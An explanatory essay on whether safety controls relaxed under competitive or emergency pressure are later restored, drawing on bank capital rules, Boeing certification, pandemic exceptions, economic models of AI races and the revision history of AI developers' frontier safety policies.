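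Faster coding could also leave developers with more temporary arrangements to clean up. Tërnava expects AI-assisted development to increase the number of feature switches. AI tools could also help remove them, and companies already use automated tools to delete unneeded switches. But the backlog will grow if programmers add switches faster than they or their tools remove them, even if most switches are eventually removed.

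## Is it different when the pressure comes from competitors?

An organisation that relaxes a control because of its rivals may promise to restore it once they adopt the same control. The exception then has a condition for ending, but meeting it depends on the rivals, who may be waiting too. EU law used this kind of condition for bank capital rules, and some AI developers have since written their own.

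### The Basel delays

The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and regulators from the main financial centres agree common standards, adopted stricter capital rules for these losses in 2016 and a final version in 2019. The rules apply to a member's banks only once that member writes them into its own law, and the committee cannot force it to do so.

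An EU law of 2024 set 1 January 2025 as the start date for the rules on banks' trading. It allowed the European Commission to postpone the rules by up to two years, or soften them for up to three, if other countries departed significantly from them. Banks can easily sell trading services across borders, so stricter rules in one place may drive business to another.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) reports that by June 2024 Canada and Japan had applied the rules, but the United States had not made clear when or how it would. The Commission postponed them by a year, then in 2025 by another year, which used up its power to delay them. The European Banking Authority's *EBA statement confirming its response to the European Commission’s Delegated Act* (2025) also kept in place a letter advising national supervisors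 not to enforce some related rules.

Britain delayed the whole package that includes these rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority cited uncertainty about American timing, along with competitiveness and growth. But it kept 1 January 2030 as the date the rules take full effect by shortening the phase-in period for banks.

| Decision | Start date after the decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
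| Basel Committee, March 2020 | 1 January 2023 | The pandemic |
| EU, July 2024 | 1 January 2026 | The United States had no clear plan |
| Britain, September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | Responses from banks and others; other countries' timing |
| Britain, January 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Uncertainty about the United States; competitiveness |
| EU, June 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Lack of progress elsewhere |
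| EU, June 2026 | 1 January 2027, with relief until 31 December 2029 | Delays and differences elsewhere, especially in the United States |

The relief of June 2026 lets a bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules apply a multiplier that cancels the increase. If a bank needs €1 billion of capital under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones, its multiplier is 0.8 and it still needs €1 billion. The limit on delays brought the rules into force, but a bank that uses the multiplier does not have to hold the extra capital. The relief lasts as long as the law allows. Retail Banker International reported that EU governments and the European Parliament had six months to block it.

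The United States published a new Basel III proposal in March 2026 but set no deadline. According to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026), the lack of a deadline makes it harder for banks' risk teams to get the resources to prepare. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress that she expected the Fed to adopt the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

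Even if the United States adopts its proposed rules, the EU and Britain may not apply the Basel standard in full, because the US proposal differs from it. The European Commission planned to begin work on permanent changes to keep EU banks on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). Britain has postponed its rules on banks' own risk models until 2028, and in September *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) described Britain's difficulty in matching the American version. Both the EU and Britain first waited for the United States to apply the Basel standard, and are now considering how far to copy the American departures from it.

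Waiting also made the rules more expensive to apply. Banks that use their own models need plenty of price data, and the new rules require more capital where data are scarce. Data suppliers had developed few products for these models because few banks anywhere had adopted them under the new rules. The Commission then cited the resulting capital cost as a reason for relief. Delay in one country encouraged delay in others. Canada postponed some of its other reforms in 2024 over competitive concerns, according to Investment Executive's *U.K. delays final Basel reforms, again*.

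These delays postponed a stricter control but left the older rules for trading losses in force, so they did less harm than suspending those rules might have. Apart from their concerns about competition, many banks thought the new rules were badly designed. Regulators who agreed had a reason to wait regardless of what the United States did.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for years, ordered 260 jets from Airbus, and within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on its existing 737. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings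 triggered the software on two flights of the new 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Congress authorised the practice in 1950, and from 2009 Boeing itself chose and supervised the employees. The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing during the MAX project, going from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

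Investigators disagreed about how much competition contributed. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Its best evidence was that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions before flying the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason not to draw attention to new software. Earlier that year, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had reported that the certification system was sound and that treating the MAX as a new design would not necessarily have made it safer.

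Delegation began decades before the A320neo, largely because the FAA lacked the staff to check everything itself, so competition did not create it. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable accident, which suggests that Boeing's own decisions mattered a lot. Competition probably explains why Boeing updated an old design and tried to avoid extra training, but it explains less well why the FAA missed the danger.

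In November 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the final inspection of each new MAX and began issuing the airworthiness certificate that Boeing needs to deliver it. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. The FAA did all of this work itself until 29 September 2025, when it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. It said this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process. The FAA based its decision to return work on Boeing's production quality, which it could judge regardless of what Airbus was doing.

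A final inspection checks for faults in how an individual aircraft was built, so it would not have caught a design flaw shared by every MAX. Congress addressed design certification separately in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who certify designs on the agency's behalf and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

### An experiment with a rival

We can't observe how the MAX project would have gone without competition from Airbus. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied rivalry in an online game instead. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other player to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe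 one 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, which was usually far more than the rounds paid. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had made the unsafe choice in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

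After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% in each of the others. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

Most clearly, players tended to match their rival's last move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance of choosing unsafe to about 66%. The effect was much smaller, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore have come from pairs in which both players were aggressive from the start.

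The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Four of the main analyses included a player's position in the race. Only one found that players who were behind chose unsafe significantly more often, and that result held only when both players had just chosen safe.

These patterns came from unplanned analyses. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Unsafe choices paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so players had a reason to make them even if they didn't care about keeping up. A setback hurt only the winner, while a real accident can also hurt customers, bystanders and the rival. But if players do imitate each other, one company's return to a safeguard could also encourage another's.

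### When can two rivals both hold back?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms developing a technology. Each can move at any speed from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace slower than full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. While it is beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

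Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, they grow by 5%. A firm's value, in years of current profit, is

1 / (discount rate + annual disaster risk − profit growth).

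Keeping pace carries no disaster risk, so it is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of profit. The value of racing depends on the disaster risk, which this example holds constant above the safety limit.

| Annual disaster risk when racing | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 years | 10 years | Racing |
| 7% | 8.3 years | 10 years | Either |
| 12% | 5.9 years | 10 years | Keeping pace |

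Racing adds five percentage points of profit growth, so once the risk exceeds 5%, both firms would prefer that they both slow to the pace of safety research. But if a firm leads a rival that always races, slowing down means giving up ten points of its own growth while the rival keeps catching up, so it is better off slowing down only if the risk is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each firm slows down if it expects the other to and races otherwise.

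After a long race, even firms that would have preferred to keep pace with safety research may not want to stop. They would have to pause until the research caught up, earning no extra profit while still facing the risk of disaster. Two evenly matched firms that had raced for 20 months would need a 20-month pause, which is roughly the longest worth taking if the risk is 7%. If they had raced for longer, both would rather continue. Firms that promised to restore a safeguard later may therefore no longer want to, even if the danger and the rivalry haven't changed.

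Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At a 7% risk, a firm would have to hide its progress for almost five years before cheating became worthwhile, but at 5.5%, one year would be enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could reveal progress before a product is released.

In this version of the model, firms hold back because any detected cheating would start a permanent race. That threat may prevent a relaxation, but if it fails, the safeguard never returns. In another version, firms can see each other's progress, and a leader that is not too far above the safety limit stops until its rival catches up. The two then keep pace with each other, so firms can restore safe conduct after a lapse. Both versions assume that the firms know the size of the risk and cannot speed up safety research. Real firms may disagree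 about the risk, and one that believes it is 3% will race against one that believes it is 12%.

### When competition strengthens a control

Competition can raise safety if buyers can see which products are safer. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Only three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers redesigned many of their cars to improve their results. But they mainly improved what the test measured. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

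Shared liability gives companies a reason to care about their rivals' safety. If damages from an accident at an American nuclear plant exceed the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute to the compensation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry also set up an institute to inspect and grade its plants. Operators knew that another serious accident could turn the public against all of them. But most operators were local monopolies at the time, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

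Companies fear falling behind much less when a rule applies to all their rivals at once. The US leverage ratio exclusion ended for all the large banks in 2021, so none had to accept a stricter rule alone. Because the surgeon general halted every company's polio vaccine in 1955, not just Cutter's, no manufacturer could gain from another's pause.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three AI companies to compare a common rule with restraint by one company. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, but it keeps any commercial advantage from arriving first. In the main example, the safety benefit needed to justify a month's delay was 33 times as large for a racing company as for a rule covering all three. The race took 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximized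 the companies' joint profits took 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. When one company slowed down alone, its rivals slowed only part of the way.

In Gan's model, a rule that applied to all three companies worked much less well if it did not limit their speed. When they all had to raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%, partly because they raced faster.

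A common rule also needs someone who can make rivals follow it. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard for banks and could threaten to apply it to foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London. That helped bring Japan and other countries into the first Basel agreement a year later. In the recent delays, the United States itself held back, and Britain and the EU chose to wait for it.

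## Which conditions predict that a control comes back?

Most of the exceptions described so far are well documented because something went wrong or because officials had to justify each renewal. Lists compiled during an emergency, before anyone knew how each exception would end, are less biased towards disasters. The pandemic produced several such lists, though each has gaps.

### Counts from the pandemic

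Brookings' *Emergency rulemaking in response to COVID-19* covers 85 rules that US federal agencies issued between March and July 2020 without first asking for public comment. About 79% had a time limit, with 62 due to expire on a set date or after a set event and five when the national emergency ended. Agencies called only 14 rules temporary. Most of the others were "interim final" rules, which take effect at once but may change after public comment.

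These figures show what agencies promised at the start, not what they did when the dates arrived. Many of the rules also did not relax a safety control. At least 31 carried out the pandemic relief law, many by setting the terms of business loans, and one restricted exports of protective equipment. The study excludes waivers and forbearance, which probably made up many of the roughly 600 temporary actions the White House budget office counted.

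*Regulatory quality and COVID-19*, a 2020 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that most governments described their emergency laws as temporary and that expiry clauses were common. It also found that some governments had moved the staff who normally scrutinise regulations to crisis work. Those staff would have been useful later for deciding which exceptions to end.

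The British government published a list of *Rules that have been relaxed to help businesses* and last updated it on 1 October 2021. It has 38 headings, half for measures that had ended and half for measures still in force. Of the 19 still in force, 13 had an end date and six did not. (Pavement licences for cafés appear twice, and insolvency measures appear in both halves of the list.)

Only six of the headings clearly concern safety. Four of those relaxations had ended: the MOT exemption, a training exemption for lorry and bus drivers, and two exemptions for drivers carrying dangerous goods. The two still in force, on delivery drivers' hours and approval of new hand sanitisers, had no end date. Six cases are too few to show that the lack of an end date mattered, and the list stops too early to show what happened next. Some measures that had end dates in October 2021 outlasted them, such as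 the pavement licences, which Parliament later made permanent in England.

An exception can also remain in law after people stop using it. In March 2020 Parliament let English councils suspend some of their duties to assess people's care needs. Community Care's *Care Act relaxations removed from statute books* reports that eight of 152 councils used the exception, none of them after June 2020. In March 2021 the government decided to remove it, and the change took effect that July. A count of laws would therefore show a relaxation of 16 months, although councils had returned to the ordinary rules within about three months.

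In November 2020, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published a list of 382 pandemic actions. In *Regulatory Relief To Support Economic Recovery* (2020), HHS said that some would remain temporary and others would become permanent, with or without changes. It asked the public which actions belonged in each group and did not sort the list itself. The actions range from the methadone exception, which became permanent, to later deadlines for research grants, so even a full record of their outcomes would cover paperwork as well as safety controls.

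The best evidence of what officials intended to keep comes from the FDA. In March 2023, two months before the public health emergency ended, the agency announced its plans for 72 pandemic policies. *The Long (Un)Winding Road* (2023), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists the policies by title.

| FDA's plan | All policies | Titles containing "temporary policy" or "enforcement policy" |
|---|---|---|
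| End with the emergency | 22 | 8 |
| End 180 days later, or possibly later still | 22 | 18 |
| Revise and keep | 24 | 5 |
| Not tied to the emergency | 4 | 0 |

The last column is more useful because many of the 72 policies relaxed nothing. Some advised companies on how to develop vaccines, and one told manufacturers to test alcohol for methanol. Policies with either phrase in their titles usually announced that the FDA would temporarily not enforce a rule. The agency planned to end 26 of those 31 policies, or 84%. Titles are a rough guide, however, and miss some relaxations, such as a policy that allowed alternative procedures for handling donated blood. The list also leaves out exceptions that the FDA had already ended, including those for antibody tests and hand sanitiser, so the share of all its exceptions that it ended or planned to end was probably higher.

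These were plans that the FDA reserved the right to change. But if they are roughly representative, most of the agency's pandemic exceptions ended within about four years, and the prescribing exception, which belonged to a different agency, was unusual.

### An attempt to make exceptions permanent

HHS had earlier tried to keep many more of these exceptions. Before selling a new model, makers of many medical devices must show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA had relaxed this requirement for some devices during the pandemic. In January 2021, five days before President Trump left office, HHS permanently exempted seven types of device, all gloves, and proposed to exempt 84 more.

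Three months later, under a new president, the department and the FDA withdrew the proposal. HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) explains that HHS had relied entirely on the number of harmful events in an FDA database. These counts cannot show how often a device causes harm, because people do not report every event and nobody records how often each device is used. For 50 of the device types, HHS had considered only reported deaths. One of these had no deaths reported, but 52 injuries and 13 malfunctions. Some of the other devices measure things such as brain activity, and a wrong reading can lead a doctor to a bad decision without anyone suspecting the device.

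Not all the companies that might have benefited from the exemption defended it. According to Inside Health Policy's *FDA Scraps Trump-Era Plan*, both industry and health care providers raised concerns about patient safety. Established manufacturers had already passed the review, so they may have had little to gain from making it easier for new rivals to enter the market.

Morgan Lewis' *Trump Administration's Midnight Rulemaking to Exempt Certain Class I and II Devices* (2021) describes how the FDA also reinstated the review for gloves. But the temporary exception still applied to all these devices, so in practice the review did not return until later. Anyone who recorded only the formal rule would have dated the restoration too early. The *COVID-19 Regulation Tracker*, a database from the think tank American Action Forum, has a separate category for requirements that US agencies reimposed,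 but it stopped adding entries in September 2021, well before many exceptions ended.

### Does an expiry date end an exception?

Most of the time limits that Brookings counted were expiry dates or similar clauses. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen found that "neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination" was the norm for such clauses in the US Congress. Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992 and a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. But it extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect on hiring. Gersen acknowledged that his evidence was anecdotal and that nobody had comprehensively compared temporary and permanent laws.

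The weapons ban was itself a safety control, so its expiry removed protection. An expiry date helps whichever side prefers the outcome when nobody acts. It favours restoration only when it applies to the exception to a control and the control itself is permanent.

Gersen explained that an expiry date requires a law's supporters to win again each time it runs out. Without a date, opponents have to repeal the law, which is usually harder than blocking a new one. But a date only a year or two away also gives opponents a reason to wait for it instead of seeking repeal. So a date makes an exception less likely to last only if its supporters have a real chance of losing the renewal.

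A calculation with invented figures shows how much the chance of renewal matters. If an exception has no expiry date and opponents have a 5% chance of repealing it each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting four years (0.95⁴). If it expires annually instead and supporters have a 90% chance of winning each renewal, it has a 66% chance of surviving four renewals (0.90⁴). If supporters have a 99% chance of winning each renewal and opponents have stopped trying to repeal the exception, its chance of surviving rises to 96% (0.99⁴), which is higher than if it had no expiry date.

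Some US tax breaks come close to that last case. According to Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders*, Congress temporarily renewed a credit for business research 16 times after 1981, then made it permanent in 2015. Tax Policy Center's *The Perpetual, Immortal, Eternal, Never-Ending Tax Extenders* counts eight extensions of an employment credit since 1996 and six of a tax break for buying equipment since 2002. These tax breaks are among the most often renewed, so they show that expiry dates can be postponed repeatedly but not how often that happens.

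Complete lists of expiring tax provisions also show frequent renewal. In December 2014 Congress revived most of the provisions that had expired a year earlier, according to *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 ("Tax Extenders")* (Sherlock, 2015). A year later it extended all 52 that had expired at the end of 2014, according to *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2016 ("Tax Extenders")* (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The number of these provisions has since fallen, but the Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to Congress making many of them permanent.

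Congress renewed these provisions in batches, which helps explain why so many survived. If each of the 52 tax breaks needed its own law, some would probably fail, but a single law lets weak provisions pass along with popular ones. Weak safety exceptions could survive in the same way if a minister renewed a long list of them with one signature.

Evidence from tax breaks probably overstates how often safety exceptions are renewed. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Tax Extenders* explains that some tax provisions are temporary only because their supporters cannot find the money for more than a year or two at a time. Those supporters wanted a permanent law from the start. Safety exceptions usually have no such budget problem, although supporters may still accept an expiry date to win votes, as happened with parts of the Patriot Act. Congress can also revive a lapsed tax credit and pay companies for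 the missing months. But when an exception to a safety test lapses, companies have to start testing again, and some may find they can manage the tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether expiry dates lead to better decisions. Gersen thought they could, because lawmakers know more by the time they reconsider a law and any panic has had time to fade. Kysar (2011), also a law professor, argued that expiry dates do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The hiring credit supports Kysar, since lawmakers had good evidence against it and extended it anyway. But lawmakers who ignore evidence when a law is up for renewal might also ignore it if the law had no expiry date, so such cases show that an expiry date is not enough on its own, not that it is useless.

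Gersen identified another problem with treating a temporary law as an experiment. People may behave differently because they expect the law to end. A factory that expects inspections to resume next year has a reason to keep its equipment in order, which it might not have if inspections were abolished. A year without inspections could therefore go well even if abolishing them permanently would be dangerous.

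Temporary rules can also change habits. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) proposed using short-lived laws to nudge people towards better choices, in the hope that the change would outlast the law. Similarly, staff who get used to working without a safety check during a temporary exception may keep skipping it after the rule returns.

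### Twenty cases compared

The table below compares 20 exceptions from finance, medicine, transport and software on seven conditions. It leaves out accelerated drug approvals and programmers' comments because each is a large group of exceptions with varied outcomes. "Tools" include equipment, data and, for gold payments, the gold itself.

| Control and outcome | If nobody acts | Is the end of the pressure observable? | Who decides | Staff and tools kept? | Organised beneficiaries | Was harm visible? | Evidence that the control was unnecessary |
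|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England note limit, 1857: back in six weeks | Control returns | Yes | Ministers and Parliament | Yes | Few | No | Some |
| Polio vaccine tests: back in six weeks | Stays off | Yes | Surgeon general | Yes | Few | Yes | No |
| Antibody test review: partly back in seven weeks | Stays off | Yes | FDA | Yes | Some | Yes | No |
| Chrome's cookie rules: back in about four months | Stays off | Partly | Google | Yes | Few | No | No |
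| British MOT test: back in ten months | Control returns | Yes | Ministers | Yes | Few | No | No |
| British business-loan checks: back in 11 months | Control returns | Partly | Ministers | Yes | Some | Later | No |
| US leverage ratio: back in a year | Control returns | Yes | Federal Reserve | Yes | Strong | No | Disputed |
| Hand sanitiser rules: back in 21 months | Stays off | Yes | FDA | Yes | Few by the end | Yes | No |
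| Ban on old encryption in Internet Explorer: over two years late | Stays off | Partly | Microsoft | Yes | Some | No | No |
| British bank buffer: back in about three years | Stays off | Partly | Bank of England committee | Yes | Strong | No | No |
| Indian bad-loan rules: back in over six years | Stays off | Yes | Reserve Bank | Yes | Strong | Hidden | No |
| US gold payments: back in 17 years | Stays off | Partly | Congress | No | Strong | Yes | No |
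| British gold payments, 1797: back in 24 years | Control returns | Partly | Parliament | No | Strong | Yes | No |
| Ban on copied weight-loss drugs: back in law, not fully in practice | Stays off | Yes | FDA | Yes | Strong | Partly | No |
| Examination before online prescribing: replaced by other checks | Control returns | Yes | DEA | Yes | Strong | Partly | For one drug |
| Northern Ireland vehicle tests: still off for some cars | Control returns | Partly | Minister responsible for the tests | No | Few | No | No |
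| EU capital rules for trading losses: delayed to 2027, then softened | Control returns | Partly | European Commission | Partly | Strong | No | Disputed |
| Methadone take-home limits: dropped for good | Control returns | Yes | SAMHSA | Yes | Some | Little found | Yes |
| Shuttle launch constraint: waived until the accident | Control returns | No | Project manager | Partly | Some | Misread | Seemed so |
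| Staged release of CrowdStrike's files: began after an outage | Stays off | No | CrowdStrike | Partly | Few | Only in the outage | Seemed so |

Many of these entries are judgements. For example, the end of the pandemic emergency was easy to observe, but the DEA later justified its prescribing exception on the grounds that patients relied on it, and that reliance had no obvious end.

### Which conditions separate the outcomes?

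The clearest difference is whether the staff and tools needed to apply a control were still available. They were for all eight controls that came back at least partly within two years, and no control came back that quickly where staff or tools were missing or incomplete. But having them was not enough. The Reserve Bank of India could have applied its ordinary rules on bad loans years earlier than it did, and doctors never lost the ability to examine patients.

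Controls also came back less often when organised beneficiaries of the relaxation opposed their return. Only one of the eight controls that faced strong opposition came back within two years, compared with seven of the other 12. As with the medicine exceptions, though, the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of what users would lose if the control returned.

Controls came back sooner where outsiders could tell that the pressure had ended. Six of the ten controls in that group returned within two years, compared with two of the other ten. Even when outsiders can tell, officials can give a new reason to extend the relaxation, as the DEA did, or the harm can stay hidden, as India's bad loans did.

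In this sample, controls that were set to return automatically came back as often as controls that would stay off unless someone acted. Four of the ten in each group were back within two years. This fits Gersen's view that whether a law is formally temporary need not determine how long it lasts. But the way these cases came to be recorded could hide a real effect of expiry dates.

Expiry dates can work more often than the known cases suggest. Suppose that 100 exceptions have expiry dates, and that 90 end on time and ten roll over. A researcher finds all ten rollovers, because each produces an announcement and some controversy, but only nine of the 90 quiet endings. In the researcher's sample, expiry dates would fail more often than they succeed, although they worked 90% of the time.

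It is harder to tell whether restoration depends on who decides. Ministers, regulators and companies have each restored some controls quickly and others slowly. It may matter more whether the people deciding would have to deal with the consequences of restoring the control. The manager who waived the shuttle's launch constraint was responsible for getting the booster ready to fly, and the Northern Irish minister would have to answer for longer queues. But Google also had an interest in keeping websites working, and it still restored its cookie rules within months.

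Visible harm can bring a control back quickly, as it did for the polio vaccine, but it is not necessary. The note limit, the MOT test, the cookie rules and the leverage ratio all returned without a disaster. Visible harm is also not always enough, since the pound and the dollar visibly lost value long before gold payments resumed.

Methadone is the only case where fairly good evidence that a control was unnecessary came before a decision to drop it. The shuttle's safe flights and CrowdStrike's earlier files only seemed to provide such evidence. By 1857 there was some evidence that the note limit made panics worse, but the government restored it.

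### Cases that break the pattern

The US leverage ratio came back on time although large banks lobbied against it. Four conditions favoured its return: the relaxation had an expiry date, the Treasury market had recovered, regulators had given written assurances, and the banks themselves admitted that none of them would fall short of the requirement. This one case cannot show which condition mattered most.

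Northern Ireland's vehicle tests are an exception of the opposite kind. The government had too few test lanes, so car owners did not need to campaign for the exemption. If the new centres had opened on time, the tests might have returned as smoothly as they did in Great Britain.

The British bank buffer had no expiry date, and banks had good reason to want it kept at zero, yet the Bank of England committee restored it in full through its quarterly decisions. This suggests that a scheduled decision by people who value the control may work as well as an expiry date, at least when those people are largely protected from pressure by whoever would have to pay for it.

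Internet Explorer's old encryption lasted longer than its row in the table would suggest, given that Microsoft had the tools to remove it and the remaining users were not an organised lobby. How much those users depended on it seemed important, as dependence did in the medicine cases, but none of the seven conditions directly measures this.

### Why these cases cannot rank the conditions

Even if each of the table's seven conditions were reduced to yes or no, there would be 128 possible combinations, and 20 cases can cover at most 20 of them. Conditions also tend to occur together. The two gold payment cases, for example, involved strong opponents, an end that was hard to judge and a shortage of gold, so we can't tell which of these caused the delay.

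A pattern may also be due to chance. If staff and tools had no effect on timing, there would be about a 2% chance of all six cases without them being among the slower ones. But testing seven unrelated conditions gives about a 30% chance of finding at least one pattern that passes the usual 5% test by chance alone (1 − 0.95⁷). These calculations also assume a random sample, while these cases came from records of well-known successes and failures.

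Small changes in classification would alter the results too. British lenders still had staff who could check borrowers in 2020, but the system for catching people who applied to several lenders was not ready when the loan scheme opened. Counting that as a missing tool would give the table one control that came back quickly without the necessary tools. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, which can influence judgements such as whether the end of the pressure was observable.

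A better study would start with a complete list, such as the 382 health department actions, and select the safety controls without knowing their outcomes. One researcher could then record the conditions on the first day, and another could record when each control returned. Survival analysis would account for exceptions that were still in effect.

### What a rule-writer can set

The people who write an exception can choose what happens if nobody acts, who decides whether to extend it and what evidence that decision requires. They can tie its end to something outsiders can measure, such as the number of days drivers wait for a test. They can also require a separate decision on each exception, so that weak ones don't survive as part of a package.

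The people who grant an exception can partly control how strong its beneficiaries are. Closing it to new users leaves fewer people with a reason to defend it, which was one advantage of the DEA's first plan to end the prescribing exception for new patients a year before existing ones. Charging for the exception can have a similar effect, as the Bank of England's 10% interest rate did in 1857. But a high charge defeats the purpose if the people who most need the exception cannot afford it.

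Other conditions depend largely on luck. Nobody could choose whether a contaminated vaccine would cause illness within days or decades, or whether Rutherford Hayes would win the 1876 election. The deadline for comments on the proposal to exempt 84 types of medical device fell after a change of president, and the proposal might have survived otherwise. Rule-writers cannot decide when a shortage ends, although they can sometimes help to end it.

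Organizations can mostly choose whether to keep the staff and tools a control needs, and the cheapest way to keep them may be to continue running a small part of the control. Suppose an authority that normally tests a million cars a year suspends the requirement but still tests a random 2%. Its inspectors stay in practice, and it gets 20,000 results. If 10% of those cars fail, the authority can estimate the failure rate among all cars to within about 0.4 percentage points. It would soon notice if owners had stopped maintaining their brakes. If the failure rate did not change, that would be better evidence for dropping the test than a year without a reported disaster. Sampling would be much less informative for a control that guards against a rare accident.

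## Have AI developers restored safeguards that they weakened?

A frontier safety policy lists the dangerous abilities an AI developer will look for in its most advanced models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. In most of these policies, the company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, it will strengthen protection against misuse and theft before going further. The company writes the policy, judges whether a model has reached that level and can change the policy, although laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish something similar.

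Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A developer can weaken its written policy without changing the safeguards it uses, or quietly test less while the policy stays the same. Anyone can compare the published versions of a policy, but it is harder to find out what happens inside the company because most of the evidence comes from the company's own statements or from unnamed employees.

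### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a log of the changes since 2023. Several updates tightened one rule and loosened another, so the last column of the table below is a judgement.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; one threshold no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically; new threshold for AI research; new internal reports | Mixed, and a change of kind: required results replace some listed controls |
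| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two; a promise to prepare tests in advance dropped | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to pause removed; public risk reports and safety goals added | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure; a change of kind |
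| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; company states that it may pause whenever it sees fit | Little change |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons rewritten | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer employees see complete risk reports; company must disclose when it redacts them | Mostly weaker |

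When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted that it had not fully complied with version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. The new version doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and the company thought the lapses had created minimal risk, but in both cases it relaxed the requirement it had failed to meet.

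In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level. The company's policy page mentions the new promise, but readers had to open the policy itself to learn that the old one had been dropped.

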